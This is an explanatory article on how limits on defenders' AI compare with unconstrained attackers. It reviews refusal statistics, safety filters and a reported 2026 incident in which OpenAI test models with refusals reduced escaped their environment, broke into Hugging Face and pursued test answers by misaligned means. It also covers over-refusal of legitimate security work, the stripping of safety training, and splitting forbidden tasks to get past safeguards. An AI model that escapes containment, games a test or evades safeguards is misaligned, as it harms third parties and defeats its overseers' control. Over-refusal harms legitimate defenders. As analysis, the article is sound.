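# Restraint asymmetry between law-abiding AI defenders and unconstrained attackers

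## What is the asymmetry, and why do people worry about it?

Restraint asymmetry is the difference in limits on what defenders' and attackers' AI systems may do. It is clearest in which machines each side's systems may access. An attacker can send an AI system into any machine it can reach, while a defender's system may access only machines its operator has authority over, even when the operator knows which other machine the attack is coming from.

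Here, a defender is a person, organization or state that uses AI to prevent or stop harm and accepts legal responsibility for how it does so. An attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or an out-of-control AI system that does not accept the defender's limits. A vigilante who breaks into a gang's server to stop a fraud may mean well, but is not a defender because they have given up that legal responsibility.

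The worry became practical once AI systems could carry out most of an attack themselves. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters" while models attack websites on their own. At about the same time, defenders were running into the models' limits. The model-hosting company Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that commercial AI models would not help it study a July 2026 break-in.

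### Four kinds of limit

Most defenders have less say over the law than over any other limit on what they can do. Legislatures and courts impose legal limits, which protect the owners of machines and data, including bystanders whose computers an attacker has taken over. A company cannot lift these limits, but a state sometimes can by changing the law or authorizing its own agencies to act, so a bank and an intelligence service facing the same attacker have different options. Companies also add their own rules. OODA Loop's *A Practical View of the New Cybersecurity Reality* lists internal policy, compliance requirements and privacy among the constraints on defenders who want to use AI. A company could change some of those rules at will, but others restate the law.

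Ethics can rule out defenses that the law allows. For example, a hospital's security team might be legally permitted to stop malware from spreading by cutting off the whole network, including the monitors on a ward, even if patients could suffer for it. Defenders impose ethical limits on themselves, with some pressure from their profession and the public, and these limits protect people whom a lawful defense could hurt. But defenders can drop them without a change in the law or a developer's agreement, so ethical restraint is easy to lose under pressure and hard for an outsider to check.

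Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, shutdown and limits from the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) explains that many partly learned goals give an AI system a reason to avoid any further change to its goals, so the system may resist when a developer tries to fix a mistake. A corrigible goal allows changes made through designated channels.

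Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted an agent that does not deceive its programmers, repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it as it evolves. Thornley's narrower version requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the press. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the duty to any agents the system builds, and adds that the system should pursue its ordinary goal when nobody asks for a shutdown.

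That last condition matters for defense because a corrigible system, as formally defined, works at full speed until somebody intervenes. The defender is slowed by a separate procedure, in which a human must approve a step before the system takes it. The developer trains corrigibility into the model, and the operator decides how much approval to require, so the defender can usually waive the approval but not the corrigibility. Both protect everyone, including the defender, from an AI system that has learned the wrong goal or misread the situation.

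Human attackers also want corrigible tools, meaning ones that stop when told to, because a runaway attack can expose the person who launched it. The asymmetry between them and defenders is therefore mostly that defenders have to wait for approval. Only an out-of-control AI system would not be limited by stop commands at all.

Safety training, the limit that has caused most of the recent complaints, makes a model decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. A refusal occurs when the model declines a request or a separate filter run by the provider blocks it. An over-refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request. Developers impose these limits to protect the public from people who would misuse the model.

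Much security work involves dual-use requests, whose answers would help an attacker as much as a defender. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, gives the examples of unscrambling malware code and explaining how a functional exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) works. An analyst needs both to stop an attack, but a novice criminal could also learn from them.

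*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) argues that current models handle such requests badly because they react to how closely the wording resembles harmful material instead of reasoning about the user's intent or authorization. Better reasoning would help with only some requests, because the text often contains nothing that could establish who sent it, and a criminal can also write "I am authorized to do this." The security technologist Bruce Schneier concludes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Foreign Policy, 2026) that nobody can enable AI defense without also enabling AI attack.

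Whether a defender can lift this limit depends on where the model runs. If a company hosts the model, customers cannot switch off its refusals, but the company may offer trusted access, which gives verified defenders a version that refuses less. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, including by "abliteration", which strips out the safety training. Defenders can do this lawfully in most places, and attackers can do it regardless of the law.

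### A higher price or a closed door

Limits on defenders can make defense slower, harder or less likely to succeed (a restraint cost), or rule out a defensive action altogether (a forbidden option). People who argue about the asymmetry often fail to distinguish the two.

The malware request shows how restraint can slow defenders down. According to Cisco Talos, when the model refuses, the analyst goes back to doing the work by hand. The work still gets done, but later, which may be too late during a live attack. Cisco Talos calls this friction the "safety penalty".

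As an example of a forbidden option, suppose a gang has taken over a small clinic's server and is using it to attack a bank. The bank's AI system traces the attack to the clinic and could log in through the same security hole the gang used, then delete the attack software. The bank is not allowed to do this, even with a faster model or a larger security team, because it has no authority over the clinic's machine.

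The remedy depends on whether a restraint makes defence slower or more expensive, or forbids an action outright. Money can reduce the first kind of restraint: the bank can hire more analysts, or keep a second model in reserve for requests that the first one refuses. Only permission can lift the second kind. The distinction can shift with the circumstances. If the clinic answers its phone and agrees to disconnect its machine, the apparent prohibition has only delayed the bank by an hour. But if the money leaves the bank in ten minutes, an hour's delay is as bad as a prohibition.

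### The argument

With these terms the worry fits into four steps:

1. Attackers can obtain capable AI without limits.
2. Defenders' AI has limits.
3. Some of those limits reduce the chance that a defense succeeds.
4. So defenders will lose contests they could have won, or they will loosen the limits.

The claim that attackers can obtain capable AI without limits depends on how free they are in practice, and Schneier argues in Foreign Policy that they are very free. He cites Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that rivals American ones and that anyone can download. He adds that smaller models can match the leading ones when they run inside a good harness, the software that connects a model to the world and directs its work. The Czech company Aisle used this approach to reproduce the results of Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good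 at finding software flaws. Schneier also writes that an open model cannot have guardrails. This is a slight overstatement, since open models can come with safety training, but a determined user can remove any guardrail they have.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe mostly agrees about access. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones, and notes that attackers can make them more useful by removing the safety tuning and training them further for attack. But he expects attackers to avoid relying on hosted models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. If he is right, attackers get unrestricted use of slightly outdated models. A few months is a long time in this field, but whether the lag matters depends on what the newest models can do that earlier ones could not.

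Hardly anyone disputes that defenders' AI has limits. The open questions are how often models refuse to help defenders, what law and ethics forbid, and how much human approval slows a response.

Showing that the limits reduce defensive success takes more than showing that they exist, because a real limit may not hinder defenders. For example, the ban on entering other people's machines doesn't affect a company that is checking its own software for flaws before release. Saxe counts that kind of control over one's own systems among the defenders' advantages. AI's refusal to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in is a test, in a real emergency, of whether limits reduce defensive success. The delay that human approval adds is another.

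The conclusion has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that if a limit lowers the chance of success at all, defenders will, over enough contests, lose some that they would otherwise have won. This follows directly, but defenders could still win nearly always. The strong, more alarming version is that the losses will be many or grave. That requires the contests to be close, because a defender with a large enough lead can win despite its limits. The four steps do not establish whether better-resourced defenders can do so.

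Loosening the limits carries its own risks, which the argument leaves out. The AI models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. According to Schneier's essay, they got out during an internal test of their attacking skill, which the company was running without its usual safety filters. In that case, the lack of restraint led to the attack. The case for loosening limits also depends on whether developers can relax safeguards for defenders alone, and whether competition will push defenders to weaken their own.

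The argument is part of a wider discussion of the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The concept comes from international relations and military strategy, where analysts use it to assess how likely conflict is and how opposing forces compare, as *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Restraint asymmetry is one of several influences on that balance. A society with heavily restrained defenders could still be safe if its software had few flaws.

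Talk of "the" offense-defense balance can also mislead. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, says the most important misconception is that such a thing exists. *The dual-use gap* makes a related point about cybersecurity when it asks who "us" refers to in the claim that AI will defend us. Rich and competent institutions may do well while small teams, abandoned software packages and ordinary people with phones do not, because an attacker can try one method on thousands of weak targets, while a defense has to work in each particular place. Restraints also affect some defenders more than others. Cisco Talos observes that Hugging Face was able to switch to an open-weight model during an emergency because hosting such models is its business; most organizations could not have done the same.

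### The version for general AI

So far the attackers have been people with AI tools, or AI systems about as capable as those of 2026. The forum essay *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* applies the worry to general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable person can do, in a world where many groups have it. It claims that an AI system that obeys its operators inherits their legal duties, while a hostile system has no such duties. If the law forbids the operators to break into a foreign data center or wreck a rival's computers, their AI system can't lawfully do it for them either. It may then have no lawful way to stop a hostile AI system that is preparing to do harm.

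Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post from a group that works on risks of human extinction, explains why one AI system might be needed to stop another. It argues that even if researchers learn to build general AI that reliably does what its operators want, in a world with many such systems somebody will sooner or later build one carelessly or use one maliciously. If attack has the advantage at that point, knowing how to build obedient AI does not save anyone. So anyone who claims that making AI obedient reduces the risk of extinction must also believe that obedient AI can stop careless or malicious AI, unless something else stops it first.

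Two of the alternatives people propose are that the first general AI will block all rival projects, or that it will carry out a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that prevents anyone from building a dangerous system afterwards. In a reply under the post, its author says both are illegal, which makes them forbidden options in the vocabulary above. They are also the most decisive options on the list.

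Perhaps nobody would let humanity die to comply with a computer misuse statute, but an AI system might still refuse to break it. It will refuse if its developer has trained it to stay within the law whatever its operators say, whereas operators who are desperate enough can order a system that obeys only them to break the law. Developers have good reasons to train systems to refuse, since one that commits crimes on request is dangerous in ordinary times.

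Another objection is that lawful defenses, such as better network security, faster detection and more robust infrastructure, might be enough. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is pessimistic about this. It describes someone telling a general AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and improve its own intelligence there until it has a strategy that works. Guarding one's own network does nothing against an opponent who is not on it yet. Finding the AI would require searching other people's property, so the law would restrict the defender long before it could consider a strike.

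Nobody has observed AI systems in such a conflict, and the cybersecurity record can support these arguments only by analogy. They are still reasons to think that states are the most important defenders, because a government can authorize a search on its own territory and negotiate for one elsewhere. Existential Risk Observatory proposes a treaty under which public AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could pause development when the risks are unacceptable. According to the proposal, if this prevented every unsafe project from being built, the world would need neither obedient AI nor a balance that favors defense.

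## How often do AI models refuse to help defenders?

AI models from 2024 refused about one in eight requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Models from 2026 themselves refuse far less often, but some companies have added separate filters to their strongest models, and those filters have blocked a lot of ordinary security work.

AI models refuse some defenders' requests because many of those requests are dual-use and the model can't check who is asking. The model's developers therefore have to decide whether it should err more often by helping criminals or by turning away analysts.

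### The student competition

The most detailed count comes from Campbell and colleagues, who collected requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The dataset has 2,390 exchanges, each with one request and one answer. They tested three models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Since every student had permission to do the work, they treat every refusal as a mistake. Refusals include polite deflections and answers too generic to be useful.

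| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorization | 11.6% |
| With attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization | 50.0% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
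| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

"Attack vocabulary" here means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models most often refused to help with system hardening, which means changing a machine's settings to make it harder to break into, even though this is among the most defensive kinds of security work. They never refused log analysis, in which a defender reads records of what machines have done and has little reason to use an attacker's words.

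Students who told the model that they had authorization were refused more often than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that people attempting a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) often pretend to be security researchers. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the task, the researchers had the requests rewritten without the claim, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out. Llama refused, then answered a version that called the try-out a "challenge" and left out a line about training "cyber athletes".

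The models responded to more than individual words in a request. Attack words and authorization claims together predicted refusals barely better than guessing, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. A defender who avoids the word "payload" may therefore gain little if the question is still about how an attack works.

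### Problems with the count

The models in the study are old for this field. The Claude version dates from June 2024. The study shows that safety training can make a model refuse to help defenders, but it can't show how often models do so in December 2026.

Some of the comparisons are also weaker than they look. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack vocabulary as equivalent in meaning, but the percentages only add up if about 120 requests contained attack words and the comparison group was everything else in the dataset, including easy tasks such as log analysis. The gap between 30.5% and 11.2% therefore partly reflects what the students asked for, not just their wording. The study's most dramatic figure, 50.0%, works out at about five refusals in ten requests. The rewriting test is better evidence because it is designed to hold the task fixed, but its only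 reported result concerns authorization claims.

The researchers counted refusals with a program that searches answers for phrases such as "I can't help". To check the program, three of them read 200 answers and decided by majority vote which were refusals. They counted 35% as refusals, while the program had counted 50%. The researchers conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

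The program flagged half of the sample but only 12% of the full dataset, so the sample isn't representative of the dataset. The program and the readers agreed on 80% of the sample. These figures imply 35 false alarms among the 100 flagged answers and 5 missed refusals among the 100 others. If the same error rates hold across the whole dataset, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the overall rate stays at about 12%. But the differences between types of request would shrink. The refusal rate for requests with attack vocabulary would drop from 30.5% to about 23%, and the rate for the rest would rise slightly to about 12%, so the models would be refusing the first group twice as often instead of 2.7 times as often. This correction is rough because it depends on only five missed refusals.

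The study's most serious gap is that it doesn't measure harm to defense. Its methods section describes a correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but the study reports no result. It also counts a refusal the same way whether the student rephrases and gets an answer ten seconds later or gives up on the model in the middle of an attack and may lose the server. The size of the "safety penalty" that Cisco Talos complains about depends on how common the second case is. Refusals did occur in a real emergency during Hugging Face's break-in, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

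Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to harm automated defenders more than human ones. They argue that an AI agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request, and might even report a task as finished when a refusal has stopped it. The worry is reasonable, but they studied people typing single requests, not agents.

### Judging the request instead of the requester

A model that can't trust what people say about themselves could ignore it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging each request by what the answer would let someone do. They begin with two requests for the same actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to hold passwords, copy them, and delete the past day's activity logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other only because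 the introductions differed.

The framework rates a request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much it could improve someone's defenses
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

A user might ask a model to review a private codebase. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for security flaws contributes a little. If the model also wrote an exploit for each flaw, it would be doing the main technical work of an attack. If it then found vulnerable targets on the internet and ran the exploits against them, it would be carrying out nearly all of the attack.

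A developer turns the ratings into a policy by choosing thresholds. The strictest sample policy from Linder and colleagues permits an answer only when the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate, while other sample policies use all five scales. Frequency matters because it helps distinguish requests that standard lists of attack techniques put in the same category, such as making a script start automatically on a Windows computer and doing so on a Cisco Meraki network device. Windows administrators do this routinely, whereas the Cisco request is rarer, needs more skill and involves a device on which an intruder is harder to detect.

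This approach would have removed the students' penalty for claiming authorization. It would probably also have helped with system hardening, since Linder and colleagues give their highest rating for defensive benefit to a request to configure a company's firewalls, monitoring and other protections. But a model that ignores false claims of authorization must also ignore true ones, so a tester hired by a bank to break into its systems would get the same answer as a criminal who wants the same kind of working exploit. Helping only the tester requires checking who they are, which is the purpose of trusted access.

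Campbell and colleagues want models to get better at inferring a user's intent, which is often impossible to tell from a single message. A longer conversation provides more evidence, but a model that judges each request separately can miss an attack split into pieces that each look harmless.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get past the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. In ten sessions, they split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a type of vulnerability. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Blocking all such requests would have stopped the testers, but it would also have blocked many programmers.

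Somebody would also have to automate the ratings. Linder and colleagues relied on human experts, who sometimes disagreed about how much skill a request involved. They admit that the frequency ratings are highly subjective and should probably come from data on actual requests.

### From the model to the filter

Across general topics, the best models now almost never refuse harmless requests. *XSTest*, a widely used test, combines harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones for comparison. Stanford AIMS's page on the test lists it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones. On Anthropic's own test of benign requests about sensitive subjects, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused none through the company's programming interface and 0.34% on its consumer site.

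Those tests cover many subjects besides security. For cybersecurity, Anthropic gave its models 61 benign or dual-use tasks, such as running network reconnaissance tools and analyzing the results of a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in), and ran each task ten times. Mythos 5.1 helped 98.4% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.7% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 96.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a much higher refusal rate in the student competition, 19.5%, but the tasks were different and Anthropic wrote the newer test itself. Progress has not been steady. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor but also refused legitimate requests more often.

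All of these figures describe models without their separate cyber filters, but the public gets the strongest models with filters in place. Fable, for example, is the same trained model as Mythos with extra filters added. According to Anthropic, a first check monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. After a block, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of the company's products, so a defender may still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

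Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably benign in order to catch more of the harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests a "safety margin", which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Then, in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same flaws. If so, the new filter adds very little security while interrupting programmers more often.

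Anthropic has also published what the filters are meant to block, sorting cyber requests into four groups from prohibited to benign. Incident response and malware analysis are in the benign group, so blocking them is an error. Penetration testing and exploit writing are "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 blocks deliberately even though professionals do such work every day. A more accurate filter would therefore help the hospital analyst studying malware but not the penetration tester, whom Anthropic intends to block until it can verify who is asking.

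Outside tests suggest that the first version of the safeguards made many errors. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. CSO, a security magazine, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a training organization, who found that the filters sent his routine incident response and forensics work to the older model. At launch, however, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

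The company has since loosened the filters several times. Opus 5, released in July 2026, lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's system card. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the source code is missing, because attackers do that more often. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's statement that the filters would trigger 85% less often, and notes that the share of tasks triggering them on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%.

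Fable 5.1 adopted the same rule on source code in September. Anthropic reports that it blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. On a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, the older model had to take over 60% of runs with Fable 5 and 23% with Fable 5.1. The test contains many real attacks, so some of those switches were probably right. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong.

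At Anthropic, most over-refusal now comes from the filter rather than the model, and it has been declining there since the summer. OpenAI, by contrast, says it trains GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse harmful cyber requests and adds monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version won't write even a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real. OpenAI has also trained the model so that the company can make it more cautious, across a wider range of dual-use requests, for users it has flagged as high risk. A penetration tester whose work looks like crime could plausibly be flagged.

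### Why most blocks hit legitimate users

Even a very good filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones if attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would block 99 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
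|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

The filter blocks 2,097 requests, and 1,998 of them, about 95%, come from legitimate users. To bring that share down to 50%, the developer would have to cut the rate at which the filter blocks legitimate requests from 2% to about 0.1%. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were malicious, ten times as many, legitimate users would still account for two thirds of the blocks.

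A filter can be well made and still draw many complaints from defenders. This one lets through 98% of legitimate requests and stops all but one of the malicious ones. Whether it is worth having depends on what the attackers would have done with the answers.

Whether a wider safety margin is worthwhile also depends on what the attacker could do without the model's help. If the developer widens the margin to catch the last malicious request, and wrong blocks rise from 2% to 5%, the filter stops about 3,000 more legitimate requests in order to stop one more attacker. That is a small harm if the attacker was about to shut down a water plant. But if the attacker can get the same help from an older model, as Anthropic says of the flaws in the Amazon report, the wider margin blocks more legitimate requests without preventing the attack.

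An average can also hide how unevenly wrong blocks fall on different users. Suppose security teams send 4,000 of the 99,900 legitimate requests, and all 1,998 wrong blocks fall on them. The filter then blocks about half of their requests and no legitimate requests from anyone else. A similar concentration probably explains how Fable 5's safeguards could trigger in under 5% of sessions and still stop nearly every cybersecurity question that Vals AI asked.

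## What happened when AI refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in?

In July 2026, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's Claude models to help analyze a break-in, but the models refused much of the work. The company switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis within hours. The refusals obstructed the investigation but didn't stop Hugging Face from catching the intruder, which turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had reduced those models' refusals for a test.

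### The break-in

AI agents used software flaws to get into Hugging Face's internal systems, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several groups of machines.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, an average of one every 22 seconds for almost 108 hours. The first was at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13. The agents spent part of that time preparing on outside machines. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates their entry into Hugging Face's live systems to Saturday, July 11.

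*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Failures slow an AI agent less than they slow the defender, because the agent can try another route within seconds, while the defender has to work out which of the thousands of attempts succeeded.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious events from routine activity. Several of these events together revealed the agents. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) credits the Chinese model with both detecting and analyzing the attack, but Hugging Face mentions that model only in connection with the analysis.

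The team closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It disclosed the attack on July 16, while still working out whether the agents had reached any customer data. By the end of the month, it had found that the agents had read five customer datasets and some technical records of searches, but had not affected any other customers' models or datasets.

### The refusals

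To learn what the agents had done, the team wanted AI to read the log of their actions. That meant sending large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code to hosted models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face didn't name the models at first but later identified them in its timeline as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work," as Forlini reports.

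In the student competition, models never refused to analyze logs, but they refused malware analysis about a third of the time. Hugging Face's log contained live attack code, some of which the agents had encrypted, and deciphering that code is closer to malware analysis.

Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." A more accurate filter would only partly fix this. Much of the log came from a machine the agents had used as their base, so it recorded the attack from the attacker's side. An attacker could submit the same log to find out why an attempt had failed.

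The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, trace the credentials the intruder had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and decipher most of the encrypted code. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

Running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in the log within its own systems during the analysis. With Claude, the team would have sent them to another company in the middle of a breach. That is a reason to keep a private model ready even if hosted models never refuse.

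### What the refusals cost

The saving of days comes from comparing AI analysis with the usual methods, not GLM-5.2 with Claude, so it doesn't measure the time lost to the refusals. It suggests how much time Hugging Face would have lost if it had found no usable model. Hugging Face did lose the time it spent trying Claude and setting up the replacement, but its disclosure doesn't include a figure for that.

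The refusals probably didn't prolong the attack much, if at all. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion without the models that later refused. The log runs to the last recorded action on July 13, so the team can't have finished analyzing it before the attack was over. Slow alerts may have mattered more. Hugging Face lists a fix that gets serious alerts to a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they took longer over the weekend of the attack.

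A delay after an attack can still do harm, because a stolen key works until somebody cancels it. The team needed the log to find out which keys the agents had accessed. Without that information, a defender can replace every key in the company, as Hugging Face began to do as a precaution, but this takes longer and can interrupt services that depend on the old keys.

Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents that broke in were looking for the answers to a test, not for money. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical timeline, told Forlini that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's data and demands payment, would have run those commands for real. The same delay could have done far more harm at a hospital or a bank.

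Most organizations would also have taken longer to find a substitute, since, unlike Hugging Face, few host open-weight models as a business. When a reader commenting on its disclosure asked what smaller organizations should do, another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers. If that's right, a medium-sized company could afford the hardware. But somebody would still have to install the model, connect it to the logs and check its work, which would be hard to learn during an attack.

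The refusals hindered Hugging Face's investigation but didn't prevent it. They might have come much closer to preventing an investigation at a company with no private model, no specialist staff and an intruder still inside its network.

### The attackers' missing refusals

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model had carried it out. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions. As late as July 20, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that his team had probably caught the attack before the people behind it got involved.

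On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, not human attackers, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They broke in to get some of the test's answers, which Hugging Face had.

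OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and switched off the filters it uses to stop dangerous cyber activity in its public products. Its purpose was reasonable, since a developer can't find out the most damage a model could do if the model refuses to try. But this left OpenAI relying on the test environment to contain the models, which it failed to do.

OpenAI seems to have noticed the models' escape at least two days after Hugging Face found the intruder in its own systems. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape on the weekend of July 18 and 19, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

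According to a section heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the kind of filter that obstructed the investigation could have caught the attack at its source. The case is therefore evidence against removing safeguards from AI, and also against applying them to everyone who asks about an attack.

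Missing refusals only partly explain the incident, though, because a model that never refuses but stays inside its test harms nobody. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks," meaning they pursued the goal of the test by means their developer didn't want. The refusals and filters would have been a backup for this kind of failure.

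For defenders, the risk of removing refusals depends on what the AI system can do besides answer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read records of an attack that had already happened. A bad answer about a log may mislead an analyst, but the analyst can check it. OpenAI's models had instructions to attack software, and they found a route to the internet. An agent that is free to act can break into someone else's computers before anyone checks what it is doing.

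The incident is weaker evidence about criminals. Hugging Face was right that no usage policy bound the attacker, but this was because OpenAI had loosened the limits on its own models, including one that no criminal could have obtained. An ordinary gang would have had to get past a public model's safeguards or use an open-weight model. The incident shows what a leading model without its usual limits can do to a real company, but not that criminals already have access to such models.

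### Reactions

Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, but it wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Delangue was blunter, telling Forlini that a defender in the middle of an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, and that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his team had also just run into the problem he described.

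David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's head of AI policy, argued that the US had no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. His argument holds fairly well for reading the log, because Claude's refusals protected very little when any attacker could get the same help from GLM-5.2.

Sacks's argument works less well for writing attacks, where models can differ much more. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes ExploitGym results published in May. Out of 898 tasks based on real software flaws, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. Limits on the few models that are good at writing attacks could keep a valuable capability from attackers, at least until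 open-weight models catch up. Sacks also made his argument before OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were American models with reduced limits.

Willison, a software developer, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. The incident is good evidence that unequal access can obstruct a competent defender. It is harder to say whether the obstruction left Hugging Face less secure, since the company still removed the intruder and completed the analysis.

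Anthropic's rules count incident response and malware analysis as benign, so at least some of the blocks were mistakes. Hugging Face ran into them soon after Anthropic had widened Fable's filters. Anthropic has since loosened the filters, but later Claude models might still reject a log full of live attack code from a stranger.

OpenAI responded by putting stricter controls on its research systems, accepting that they would slow its research, and shutting down the prototype. It also gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models and encouraged other defenders to apply. These steps are compatible because OpenAI can supervise its own experiments more closely while refusing fewer requests from people whose identity it has checked.

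Schneier focused more on OpenAI's responsibility than on Claude's refusals. He asked why prosecutors weren't charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988, and described the worm as another experiment that escaped the lab. A reader of his blog replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law wasn't written to cover.

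## What do law and ethics forbid defenders to do?

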